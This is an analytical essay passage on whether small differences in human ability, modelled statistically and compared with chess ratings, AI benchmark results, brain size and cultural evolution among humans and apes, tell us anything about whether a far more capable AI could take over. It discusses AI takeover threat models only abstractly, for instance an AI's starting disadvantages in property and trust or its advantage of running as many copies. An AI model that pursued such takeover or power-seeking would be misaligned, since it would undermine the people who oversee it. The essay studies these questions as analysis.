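This effect is distinct from range restriction, and it weakens the explanatory version of the narrow-range reply, the claim that the ablest people hold modest positions because people differ little in ability. If people differed three times as much in ability and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.71, and a person with one-in-a-million power would have an expected ability of +3.4 SD. Even then, only about one in 40 such people would have one-in-a-million ability. The general level of ability at the top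 would be higher, however. Nearly two thirds of these people would come from the ablest thousandth of the population, compared with about one in 20 when r is 0.32. A narrow range can therefore help explain why the powerful are only moderately clever, but the ablest person would usually not be the most powerful even if people differed much more in ability.

### Extrapolating beyond the human range

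The analysis so far assumes that each unit of ability adds the same amount of power, however much ability a person already has. Suppose instead that returns level off, so that ability contributes 3(1 − e^(−a/3)) units of power, where a is ability measured from the human average. Near the average, this curve rises as steeply as the straight line, but it flattens further up and never exceeds 3. For each assumption, the table gives the chance that a person of higher ability ends up with more power than a person of average ability.

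| Gap in ability | Steady returns | Returns that level off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 59% | 58% |
| 2 SD | 68% | 63% |
| 4 SD | 83% | 70% |
| 10 units | 99% | 75% |
| 20 units | over 99.999% | 76% |

The two columns are close at the gaps that separate most people, but they differ widely at 20 units. At that gap, the abler party nearly always prevails if returns are steady, but if returns level off it loses about a quarter of the time, and would do so no matter how able it became. The correlation across the whole human population is almost the same in both cases, at 0.32 with steady returns and 0.33 with returns that level off. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) warn students that a straight line can fit data well by this measure even when the true relationship is curved.

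Researchers could still detect the bend by examining the shape of the curve instead of the correlation. A sample of just over a thousand people would be enough to find it about four times in five, and it would be unmistakable in records as large as the Swedish or Finnish ones. The plateau among top earners in Sweden matters because it might be a sign of such a bend. But it could also appear without one, if a few enormous strokes of luck lift men of ordinary ability into the highest incomes and lower the average ability there. Finnish earnings and Swedish executives' pay both keep rising up to the highest test scores, so a curve that flattens as early as this one doesn't seem to fit earnings.

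But a linear relationship within the human range is little evidence of what happens outside it. Suppose each additional SD of intelligence helps equally up to +4 SD, and any beyond that adds nothing. A party at +20 SD would then do no better than one at +4 SD, and either would beat an average party 83 per cent of the time. The army records would not show this change, because their top score groups the few people above +4 SD with many less able ones. The records would also look the same if each additional SD helped more beyond +4 SD.

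Psychologists can estimate what a correlation would be in a wider population. Karl Pearson published the formulas in 1903, and the air force used them for its pilots. Gross and Fleischman set out the conditions the formulas require in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. The relationship has to be a straight line, the scatter around it has to be equal throughout, and selection has to depend on the predictor alone. The model satisfies these conditions, so the formula is correct when it gives a rise from 0.32 to 0.71 as the spread of ability triples.

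Even in ordinary use the correction attracts criticism. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* notes that it needs accurate figures for the spread of scores in both groups, which few of the original studies report. *Predictive validities* (2009) describes a case in which it raised a correlation for an American graduate admissions test from 0.25 to 0.50, and objects that corrected figures can make a test look more useful for decisions than it is. Researchers in that case could at least have tested the missing applicants. For minds beyond the human range, nobody knows the spread, the shape of the line or the scatter around it, so a corrected correlation would only reflect the assumptions used to make the correction.

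So the human data neither refute nor support the claim that a very large gap in ability would have a very large effect. A weak correlation within the human range is consistent both with returns that continue steadily above it and with returns that stop just above the best human. A critic who cites powerless physicists against the possibility of AI takeover is extrapolating, and so is a defender who assumes that because cleverer Swedes have a better chance of reaching powerful positions, the trend continues beyond the human range. Evidence about how ability works in particular tasks, or about minds outside the human range, could distinguish the two possibilities.

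### Where the model could fail

The model adds ability to everything else, but in reality the two may multiply. *my notes on searching for outliers* associates causes that add with outcomes that cluster around the middle, and causes that multiply with outcomes such as income, where a few people have many times the typical amount. If power were ability multiplied by resources, a party ten times as able as its rival but with a hundredth of the resources would have a tenth of the rival's power. A lead in ability would then help little if someone started with almost nothing, like the lone human among lions. The model's arithmetic still works if we take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, but "units of ability" then mean ratios, and someone who starts with zero resources has no power, however able they are.

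Ability may not be independent of other sources of power. If clever children tend to have well-connected parents, the correlation includes some of the effect of the parents' influence, which makes b look too large. But if people unite against the ablest, or if the ablest prefer mathematics to politics, high ability comes with fewer other advantages and b looks too small. In the extreme case, where each extra unit of ability comes with one unit less of other advantages, the correlation is zero although b is still 1. A larger gap in ability would then show its effect only if the loss of other advantages stopped growing with it.

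The odds in the table also depend on both parties' other circumstances coming from the same distribution. That assumption is reasonable for two people picked at random, but much less reasonable for a person and a machine. If a new AI system began 20 units behind in property, rights and trust, a 20-unit lead in ability would only give it even odds. This is Grace's doubt about bad starting positions, put in the model's terms. A system that could run as thousands of copies might instead begin ahead.

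Finally, the model puts power and ability each on a single scale with equal units. This matters less than it seems for power, because the odds of coming out ahead depend only on who has more, and changing the units can't alter that. The units do partly determine whether returns "level off", since pay that rises by 10 per cent for each SD of ability makes a straight line in percentages and an upward curve in kronor. The assumption is harder to defend for ability, because an IQ point reflects how rare a score is among people, and it is unclear whether a gap of 20 SDs describes anything.

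## How wide the human range of ability is

The second premise of the narrow-range reply is that people differ much less in ability than species do. The best-known illustration of this is a drawing that Eliezer Yudkowsky used in lectures and described in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. It shows a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein marked near the left end. The two humans are almost touching, and the line continues far beyond them. Yudkowsky thinks most people instead picture a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, because humans are the only minds they have to deal with.

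Yudkowsky's argument concerns how brains are built. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he compares any genetic differences between them to tweaks to an engine. He calls the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and far smaller than the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee. He says a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky was astonished, and traced the disagreement to his own childhood reading of science fiction about planet-sized computers, though he admits that fiction is not evidence.

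However, similar design does not guarantee similar performance, and the drawing has no units. The chimpanzee's failure to tell Einstein from the village idiot is weak evidence that the two are close in ability. Someone who has never learned chess cannot tell a club player's moves from a world champion's, but the champion will beat the club player in nearly every game.

### Why IQ cannot measure the range

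IQ scores rank people within a population but don't measure how far apart they are in ability. Test-makers put raw scores in order and then assign numbers that fit the normal curve. The standard deviation of 15 is a convention, and if they had chosen 900, the same people would seem to differ sixty times as much. IQ also has no zero that stands for a complete lack of intelligence, so someone with a score of 160 is not 60 per cent more intelligent than someone with 100, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as warm as one at 10°C.

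Calling the human range of ability small requires fixed units and a comparison, such as the distance from humans down to chimpanzees or up to the best possible performance.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to build a better scale for comparing machines with people. They object that "human level" often means the average of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Instead, they define the difficulty of a task by the share of the world's population that could do it:

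level = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B is a base that the researchers estimate for each ability. With a base of 10, one person in ten can do a task at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and so on. Romero and colleagues collected results from international school surveys and public cognitive tests. They had a language model estimate how the whole world would have done on the same questions, given differences in age, schooling and language. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best version made only small errors. Nobody has tested the whole world, though, so the last step depends on the language model's unverified estimate.

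This allows comparisons between different abilities, but the unit is still rarity. A tenth as many people can do a level 3 task as a level 2 task, which does not make the level 3 task ten times harder in any other sense. With about 8 billion people alive, a base-10 scale ends just below level 10, at a task only one person on Earth can do. A task that nobody can do has no level, because zero has no logarithm. The scale can describe the spread among people in detail, but it cannot compare that spread with the distance to a chimpanzee or a superintelligence.

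### Brain size

Brain volume, unlike IQ, is measured in fixed units. Scott Alexander used it in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. In a sample of 46 American men of European descent, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The largest of the men's brains exceeds the smallest by 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest exceeds a chimpanzee's by 550 to 775. Alexander calls these differences about equal, which somewhat overstates the human range, but that range is still more than half the size of the gap between the smallest human brain in the sample and a chimpanzee's.

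The human range looks smaller in proportional terms. The SD of human brain size is about 10 per cent, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. If each SD down divides brain size by 1.1, the chimpanzee is about 12 SDs below the human average. The range from 3 SDs below that average to 3 SDs above it includes all but one person in 370 and is half as wide as that gap. A mouse has about 75 million neurons to a human's 85 billion. If neuron counts vary among people as much as brain size does, the mouse is about 74 SDs below the human average, and the human range is narrow by comparison.

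Whether one subtracts or divides can even change which of two gaps is larger. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Alexander gives figures of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by division (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2). Alexander does not know which method to use, and the figures give no reason to prefer either.

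Brain size is a poor measure of ability, correlating only about 0.3 with test scores among people. If the same relationship extended to chimpanzees, their brain size would give them IQs in the forties. Many people who score at that level can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can, so something besides size must separate the species. Alexander also points out that most mutations that harm the brain would make it less efficient without making it smaller, so differences in size would understate how much people differ in ability.

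### Ratios of performance

In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised some of the most widely used intelligence tests, compared people on capacities that have a true zero, such as running speed. The best performer in a thousand often did only two to three times as well as the worst. By this measure the human range is narrow. The range is similarly narrow for digit memory. Most people can repeat four or five digits backwards, with a standard deviation of about one digit, while a computer can store trillions.

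Few measures with a true zero cover both humans and other species. One experiment from the 1960s counted how many trials monkeys, chimpanzees and people needed to learn to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best group of humans 138. The gap between the young children and the best group was slightly larger than the gap between the children and the chimpanzees. But the experiment overstates the range that matters for power, which is the range among healthy adults, because it includes young children. It is also only one study of one task.

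Differences look much larger when researchers count what people produce. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. Some people claim a similar gap between programmers, though others dispute it. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. All these people were good enough to enter the field, so the gap between the best and the average adult would be wider. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large relative to the range of ability below it, but allows that training, temperament or several unrelated skills may account for much of the difference.

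Putnam scores also depend on how hard the questions are. With easier questions, most of the people who scored zero would have earned some points, and the winner would have had no room to extend the lead.

Wechsler's small ratios in ability and Shockley's large ratios in output are compatible if work requires several abilities at once. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of the abilities to choose a problem, solve it and write up the answer. Someone 2.5 times as good as a colleague at all three will produce almost 16 times as much.

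Small ratios can also decide contests. According to AI Impacts, the fastest runners cover 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre ones. That range is narrow by Wechsler's standard, but the mediocre runner never wins. The narrow-range reply is about contests, since power depends partly on who prevails over whom. How often the abler person wins therefore matters more than how many times abler that person is.

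### Chess ratings

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's Elo rating at about 800, an average player's at 1500 and the highest human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2882. The average player is only a third of the way from the beginner to Carlsen. The full gap is 2,082 points, close to Grace's earlier figure of 2,000, and by this measure the human range is very wide. It is wide even compared with the gap between Carlsen's record and the best machine in July 2020, which was rated 3558, or 676 points higher. That comparison is approximate because ratings for machines and people come from separate lists. AI Impacts also knows of no upper limit to chess performance.

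But an Elo gap measures the difference in skill relative to the amount of luck in the game. Suppose Carlsen and a beginner settled one game in ten by tossing a coin. The beginner would then win about one game in twenty, and the gap between them would be roughly 510 points instead of 2,082, even though neither player's skill had changed. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so a steady advantage in judgment shows up in nearly every game.

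Chess shows that differences in human ability can be large enough to be decisive. With little luck and equal starting positions, the best player beats the others almost every time. This matters for the explanatory version of the reply, which says that the ablest people do not rule because people differ too little in ability. If the ablest politicians do not dominate politics in the same way, the reason could be a narrow range of ability, with people differing less in political ability than in chess, but it could also be that politics involves more luck or that rivals start with unequal resources.

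### How long machines took to cross the range

If Yudkowsky's drawing is right, a machine that reaches the village idiot's level should pass Einstein soon afterwards. AI Impacts looked at the history of board games to find out how long machines took to cross the human range in chess, Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*).

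| Game | Machines reach beginner level | Machines surpass or match the best human | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |

The early dates are poorly supported. The chess date comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source, and the Go date depends on informed guesses. AI Impacts says machines finished crossing the human range in chess in 2006, when the highest machine rating passed the highest human one. It does not use 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove that the machine was stronger overall. In draughts, the program Chinook took the title after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer.

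Machines spent much less time below the human range. The first complete chess program seems to have played like a beginner from the start, and draughts programs took about five years to reach that level. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, inferred that a general AI would also need some time to progress from the least demanding paid work to AI research. She noted that arithmetic was an exception and that board games might be too. It is also unclear what would count as a chess program below the human range, since other animals cannot play chess and any program that follows the rules already matches a person who has just learned them.

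On several tasks, AI systems have recently crossed the range of human ability within months. In *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), test-takers infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers tested 407 people from varied occupations and paid them a fee plus $5 for each task they solved. People succeeded in 62 per cent of their attempts, and the average test-taker's score is usually given as 60 per cent. The best AI system scored 3 per cent in May 2025, which the researchers regarded as noise. By February 2026 the best systems were above 70 per cent, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports 85 per cent for Google's Gemini Deep Think. According to a calculation in the same post, people averaged at most about 53 per cent on the particular tasks used to rank AI systems.

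A system can pass the human average, however, and still score well below the best people. Chollet and colleagues found that people varied considerably in both speed and accuracy. The public ranking lists humans at 100 per cent, but this means only that at least two people solved each task, at least in part. The post's author knows of nobody who has solved all of them. On an earlier version of the test, strong people scored far above average ones. *H-ARC* (2024) found that online workers solved 64 per cent of the harder public tasks within three attempts, whereas two individual testers had scored 97 and 98 per cent on a private set. Because scores stop at 100 per cent, the test cannot show how much further ahead such people might be.

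Two smaller comparisons have the same limitation. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) gave a test of detective reasoning to five people, who scored between 0.89 and 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, just above their average, and o3-pro scored 2.14, well above the best of them. But five people are too few to show the top of the human range. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares 19 models with people of different ages. The best models of June 2026 scored 87 per cent. People averaged 85 per cent overall, and those in their twenties, the best age group, averaged 88.5 per cent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored clearly above that group too. But individual scores vary much more than the averages of age groups, so the best individuals may still have been ahead.

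The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* tries to cover more of the range by placing groups of people and AI models on one scale of technical and scientific ability. The average person gets 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, an expert in the relevant field 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. The distance from expert to top performer is as large as the distance from average person to expert. The best models passed the average person in late 2022, generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. Most of the human groups' positions are based on only two to four scores. The researchers also had to leave out 8 of 38 tests, mostly of common sense and abstract puzzles, because including them placed the average person above the experts. This happened because ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for machines, while experts had taken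 difficult scientific ones.

The same lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four. By the end of August 2026, models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and were about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles they were probably above the average person but below experts, though the average person was still ahead in four of ten runs of the statistical model. The fourth scale covers older tests that nobody had run on the newest models. Data exist for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test. The date at which machines cross the human range depends on the ability being measured.

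### Why crossing time is not distance

These histories show how long people took to build better machines, not how widely human abilities vary. Earlier chess programs took half a century to go from beginner to champion. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero covered the same range in hours, starting from random moves and playing against itself until it surpassed every human.

The time a chess program takes to cross the human range also depends on its computing methods. Grace estimates that programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. At that rate, a program improved by hardware alone would need between 35 and 69 doublings to go from 800 to 2882. Her very rough figure for people is 300 points per doubling of brain size. A machine that gained as much from each doubling of its hardware would need only about seven, although the differences between human players would be the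 same.

The similarity of human brains is also no guide to how much work it would take to improve a machine from poor human performance to excellent human performance. AI Impacts imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some can drive at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A mechanic might repair a slow car with a broken fuel tank in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design work. Someone building a first car from nothing, who has just got it to crawl, might need two centuries of invention to match the fast ones. Similarly, a brain that performs badly may be a faulty copy of an excellent design, while a machine that performs equally badly contains no such design.

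So neither the slow crossing in chess nor the fast one in ARC-AGI-2 is evidence of how wide the human range is. Crossing times are instead useful for estimating how long people will have between machines that match ordinary workers and machines that surpass everyone.

### Why people with similar brains might differ so much

Harmful mutations could reconcile Yudkowsky's point about design with Grace's about performance. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so everyone carries some. AI Impacts argues that people would therefore vary in ability no matter how hard it was to improve on the human brain. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Matthew Barnett compares this to breaking a different random part in each of a hundred identical machines. Some would stop, some would slow down and some would work as before,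 though all would still have nearly the same design.

On this account, the ablest people are those with the fewest faults. The top of the human range is the limit of one design, and other designs might have a much higher limit. Alexander accepts that mutations could explain why people vary, but thinks this leaves the main puzzle unsolved, which is why a few faults should make as much difference as there is between a mouse and an average person.

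Barnett's other explanation is training. Carlsen has practised chess for several hours a day since he was five, so his lead over someone who never plays is poor evidence of how much faster he learns. Barnett thinks people differ much less in their capacity to learn than in what they have learned. A commenter on Grace's post drew the same distinction. Measuring the range of general intelligence would require comparing people with equal training.

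Training matters a great deal. The Hungarian teacher László Polgár taught his three daughters chess from early childhood, and two became grandmasters and the third an international master. But readers of Barnett's post objected that people also learn at very different speeds, and that some find simple addition hard despite years of effort. Barnett later made a weaker claim, that people differ greatly in how fast they learn, but less than they differ in performance. If he is right, chess overstates the human range in general ability. The range could still matter, since a person who learns politics slightly faster can use the advantage for forty years.

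Unevenness within each person may account for more of the disagreement. Alexander suggests that a machine can seem human-level on average because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. His example is self-driving cars in 2017, which had excellent reflexes but coped badly with ice. People are uneven too. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) discusses people who are brilliant in many fields but bad at mathematics, and notes that a general fault, such as inefficient neurons, should make someone worse at nearly everything.

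Averaging over uneven abilities makes people look more alike. Suppose that people vary equally in 16 abilities and that the correlation between any two is 0.3. The standard deviation of people's averages across all 16 is then about 0.59 times that of a single ability. People could therefore differ greatly at chess, mathematics or oratory but much less in their overall ability to achieve goals.

Alexander also considers whether brains are badly suited to the tasks in which people differ most. He imagines a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The brain does something similar when it multiplies two-digit numbers, although it can guide a hand to a moving ball without effort. Chess beginners may all play almost as badly as possible, while a few people learn to use much more of the brain's capacity. Alexander doubts this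 explanation because people also vary widely at driving, which draws on evolved abilities.

The range could still be narrower in the abilities people use to win power. Yudkowsky guesses that much of the human brain evolved for arguing about who deserves a larger share of the meat. If so, nearly everyone would be well equipped to persuade others and form alliances. The measures above don't cover those abilities, so people could differ little in them even if they differ enormously at chess and physics.

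Alexander's last suggestion is that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences among humans are large. He imagines a zoological IQ scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is far above the chimpanzee on this scale, but Einstein is much further above the village idiot. Alexander compares this to body size, where two subspecies of blue whale differ more than a bacterium and an elephant do, because whales are so large that a modest proportional difference between them is a huge absolute one.

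The numbers are invented, and Alexander says he may be "totally on the wrong track", but they show how the second premise could be false even though every human is far more intelligent than every chimpanzee. A critic who uses his suggestion to deny that humans are nearly equal in intelligence would also have to take more seriously the possibility of a machine as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse. Alexander reasons that if evolution took brains quickly from the chimpanzee's level to Einstein's, intelligence may be easy to increase once it reaches a certain level, just as engineers could make a hydrogen bomb bigger by adding more hydrogen.

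## Whether individual intelligence explains the gap between humans and other apes

The fourth premise of the narrow-range reply is that a large difference in ability would overcome differences in birth, allies and luck. Data on people cannot support this premise, so defenders compare humans with other species. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and keep them in cages. This supports the premise only if humans gained this power through their individual intelligence, and some researchers on human evolution think individual intelligence played a smaller part than people assume.

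The comparison also depends on a single species. Grace used elephants and gnats to argue that cleverer animals do not generally control other species. Elephants and gnats hardly compete, so this example is weak by itself, but the pattern looks similar among animals with more in common. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, note that chimpanzees can solve problems that baffle monkeys, and that monkeys are far cleverer than opossums. Yet wild chimpanzees live only in parts of equatorial Africa, a smaller range than that of several monkey species. If power rose steadily with intelligence, monkeys should have more of it than opossums, and chimpanzees more than monkeys. Instead, humans have nearly all of it, which suggests that they crossed some threshold or combined intelligence with something else.

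### Two accounts of human success

*The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) develops an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey therefore evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences. Each step takes many generations. Humans overcome these defences faster by reasoning about cause and effect. A person can design a trap or find a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, while the other species can respond only by evolving. Pinker adds that prehistoric people probably caused significant extinctions of large animals whenever they first entered an ecosystem.

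One of Pinker's examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters can identify an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance. They burn material from old termite nests to smoke the burrow and seal the other exits, then listen at the ground for movement and dig. On one occasion, after several failed holes, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. His companions dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest.

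Pinker argues that reasoning, language and cooperation between unrelated people evolved together, because each made the other two more valuable, though people sometimes take his theory to mean that individual reasoning came first and culture followed. Someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish, so people lose little by sharing knowledge, which makes it useful to trade. Pinker still sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind.

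Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that no human is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats that people occupy. People can live in these places because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that they pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. In Pinker's account, which he calls the cognitive niche, people use a tool because somebody worked out why it was effective and told the others. Boyd and colleagues propose a cultural niche instead, where a tool can contain many improvements that none of its users can explain.

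Boyd and colleagues argue that copying clever individuals' discoveries to save effort would not have made humans any better adapted. Suppose the right behaviour is worth b, and the effort of working it out alone reduces that benefit by c, so an independent learner ends up with b − c. An imitator avoids this effort, but benefits only if the copied behaviour still suits local conditions, which happens with probability q. Imitators do better than learners as long as qb is greater than b − c, so imitation spreads. As it does, more people copy someone who was also copying, their information gets older, and q falls until qb equals b − c. Everyone then ends up with b − c, as they would have if nobody had ever imitated.

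Culture therefore helps a population only if it increases the supply of useful knowledge. People can increase it by learning for themselves when that is easy and copying others when it is hard. They can also copy whoever is most successful, even without understanding why that person succeeds. Finally, they can accumulate small improvements, whereas a species that cannot copy has to start again in every generation. Small improvements are much easier to find than large ones, because a small random change to a reasonably good bow has roughly an even chance of making it better, while a large change will usually ruin it.

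### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Boyd and colleagues use the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic to illustrate how much people depend on inherited knowledge. Average winter temperatures there fall to between −25 and −35°C. To survive, people needed tailored caribou clothing with several layers of footwear, and needles fine enough to leave holes smaller than the thread. They built snow houses and kept them at 10 to 20°C with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. Hunters waited at seals' breathing holes, sometimes for hours. They had no springy wood, so they made short bows from driftwood, horn and antler and strengthened them with woven sinew.

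In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed into this region with two well-equipped ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island. When food ran short, the men abandoned the ships and tried to walk out, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had already lived on the island for centuries, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

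Franklin's men had the same mental abilities as the Inuit and about two years to use them. Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough. That seems right, even though Franklin's crews were much larger than Amundsen's and therefore harder to feed by hunting. But everyone involved was human, so the comparison cannot show how much intelligence contributes. Amundsen learned what the Netsilik knew in only two winters, and no chimpanzee could have learned it from them.

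The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a cleaner case, because the same community lost its knowledge and later regained it. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows or pronged fishing spears. Without these tools, the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish that filled the streams. They remembered the tools but did not know how to make them until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them. They adopted the tools at once, and their shrinking population began to grow. For 40 years, people with normal human intelligence had failed to reinvent tools that they knew were possible and badly needed.

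### Improvement without understanding

The Polar Inuit show that individuals may be unable to reinvent a good tool. A further claim is that good tools can arise without anyone understanding them. A team that included an originator of the cultural account tested this in 2019 with 140 students in Lille. The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and whether they were balanced around it. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person.

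In 14 of these chains, the average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth. That closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap between the first students' speed and the fastest possible speed, which was about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

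In 14 other chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. This made almost no difference to speed or understanding, because most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other worse, since they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

The experiment is good evidence that a technology can improve while understanding stays the same, but weaker evidence against the importance of intelligence. The students did not move the weights at random, and many of their early guesses were sensible. They could read a speed, compare two results and copy the better one. Each chain also had 25 attempts in total, so the results don't show that five people in succession do better than one person with the same number of attempts.

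Examples from outside the laboratory show the same mixture of insight and accident. When hunters in West Greenland acquired guns, they found that their kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried fixing a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder, with little success. Younger men copied him, made poor versions and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to hold the kayak steady, and over the next 50 years other hunters refined them into a keel. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid several fish that can carry dangerous toxins. The women observe the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

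People seem well suited to learning in this way. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. The chimpanzees are more efficient with that box, but a learner who drops every step that seems pointless will also drop the ones that matter for reasons nobody knows. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the human habit also leads people to pick up false beliefs and harmful customs, provided these are common and not obviously bad.

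### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans are simply more intelligent than other apes, they should do better at every kind of mental task. If their advantage lies mainly in learning from one another, young children should do better at social tasks but not at others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, such as tracking a reward under moving cups, judging which of two amounts was larger, and following someone's gaze. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

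| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68 per cent on the three physical scales combined, but the children scored 74 per cent on the three social scales and the chimpanzees 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which children then use to acquire most of their other abilities.

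Much of this contrast comes from two tasks with very few trials. One, learning from a demonstration, had three trials, and without it the children's lead on the social scales shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The other, the only task that required a tool, was a single trial of pulling in a reward with a stick, at which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees and 23 per cent of the children succeeded. On the other three causal tasks, such as using a noise to infer where food was hidden, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on these tasks and allow that the special human ability could be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Pinker's account at least as well as theirs.

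Guessing probably also hides some of the differences in ability on the physical tasks. An animal could succeed through a lucky guess on 90 per cent of those tasks but only a third of the social ones, which raises the physical scores of weak performers.

Other researchers have given similar tests to animals with much smaller brains. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely as well as the apes had. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a comparable result for ravens. Monkeys and ravens may reason as well as chimpanzees, or the tests may be too coarse to detect differences in reasoning. If the tests are too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that they reason equally well.

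Critics have also attacked the social half of the comparison. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019) liken such research to early intelligence tests that compared groups of people but ignored how differently life had prepared them. The University of Portsmouth's *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition* summarises their complaint that researchers compare apes raised in institutions with children raised in Western families, and use Western gestures such as pointing. New Hampshire Public Radio, which also reported the criticism, noted that most of the apes had missed the early give and take with humans that every child gets.

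Herrmann's apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and they did as well as the children at gesturing towards a cup to get a reward. Upbringing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though it could explain some of it. Nobody has raised enough apes and children in the same way to settle the question.

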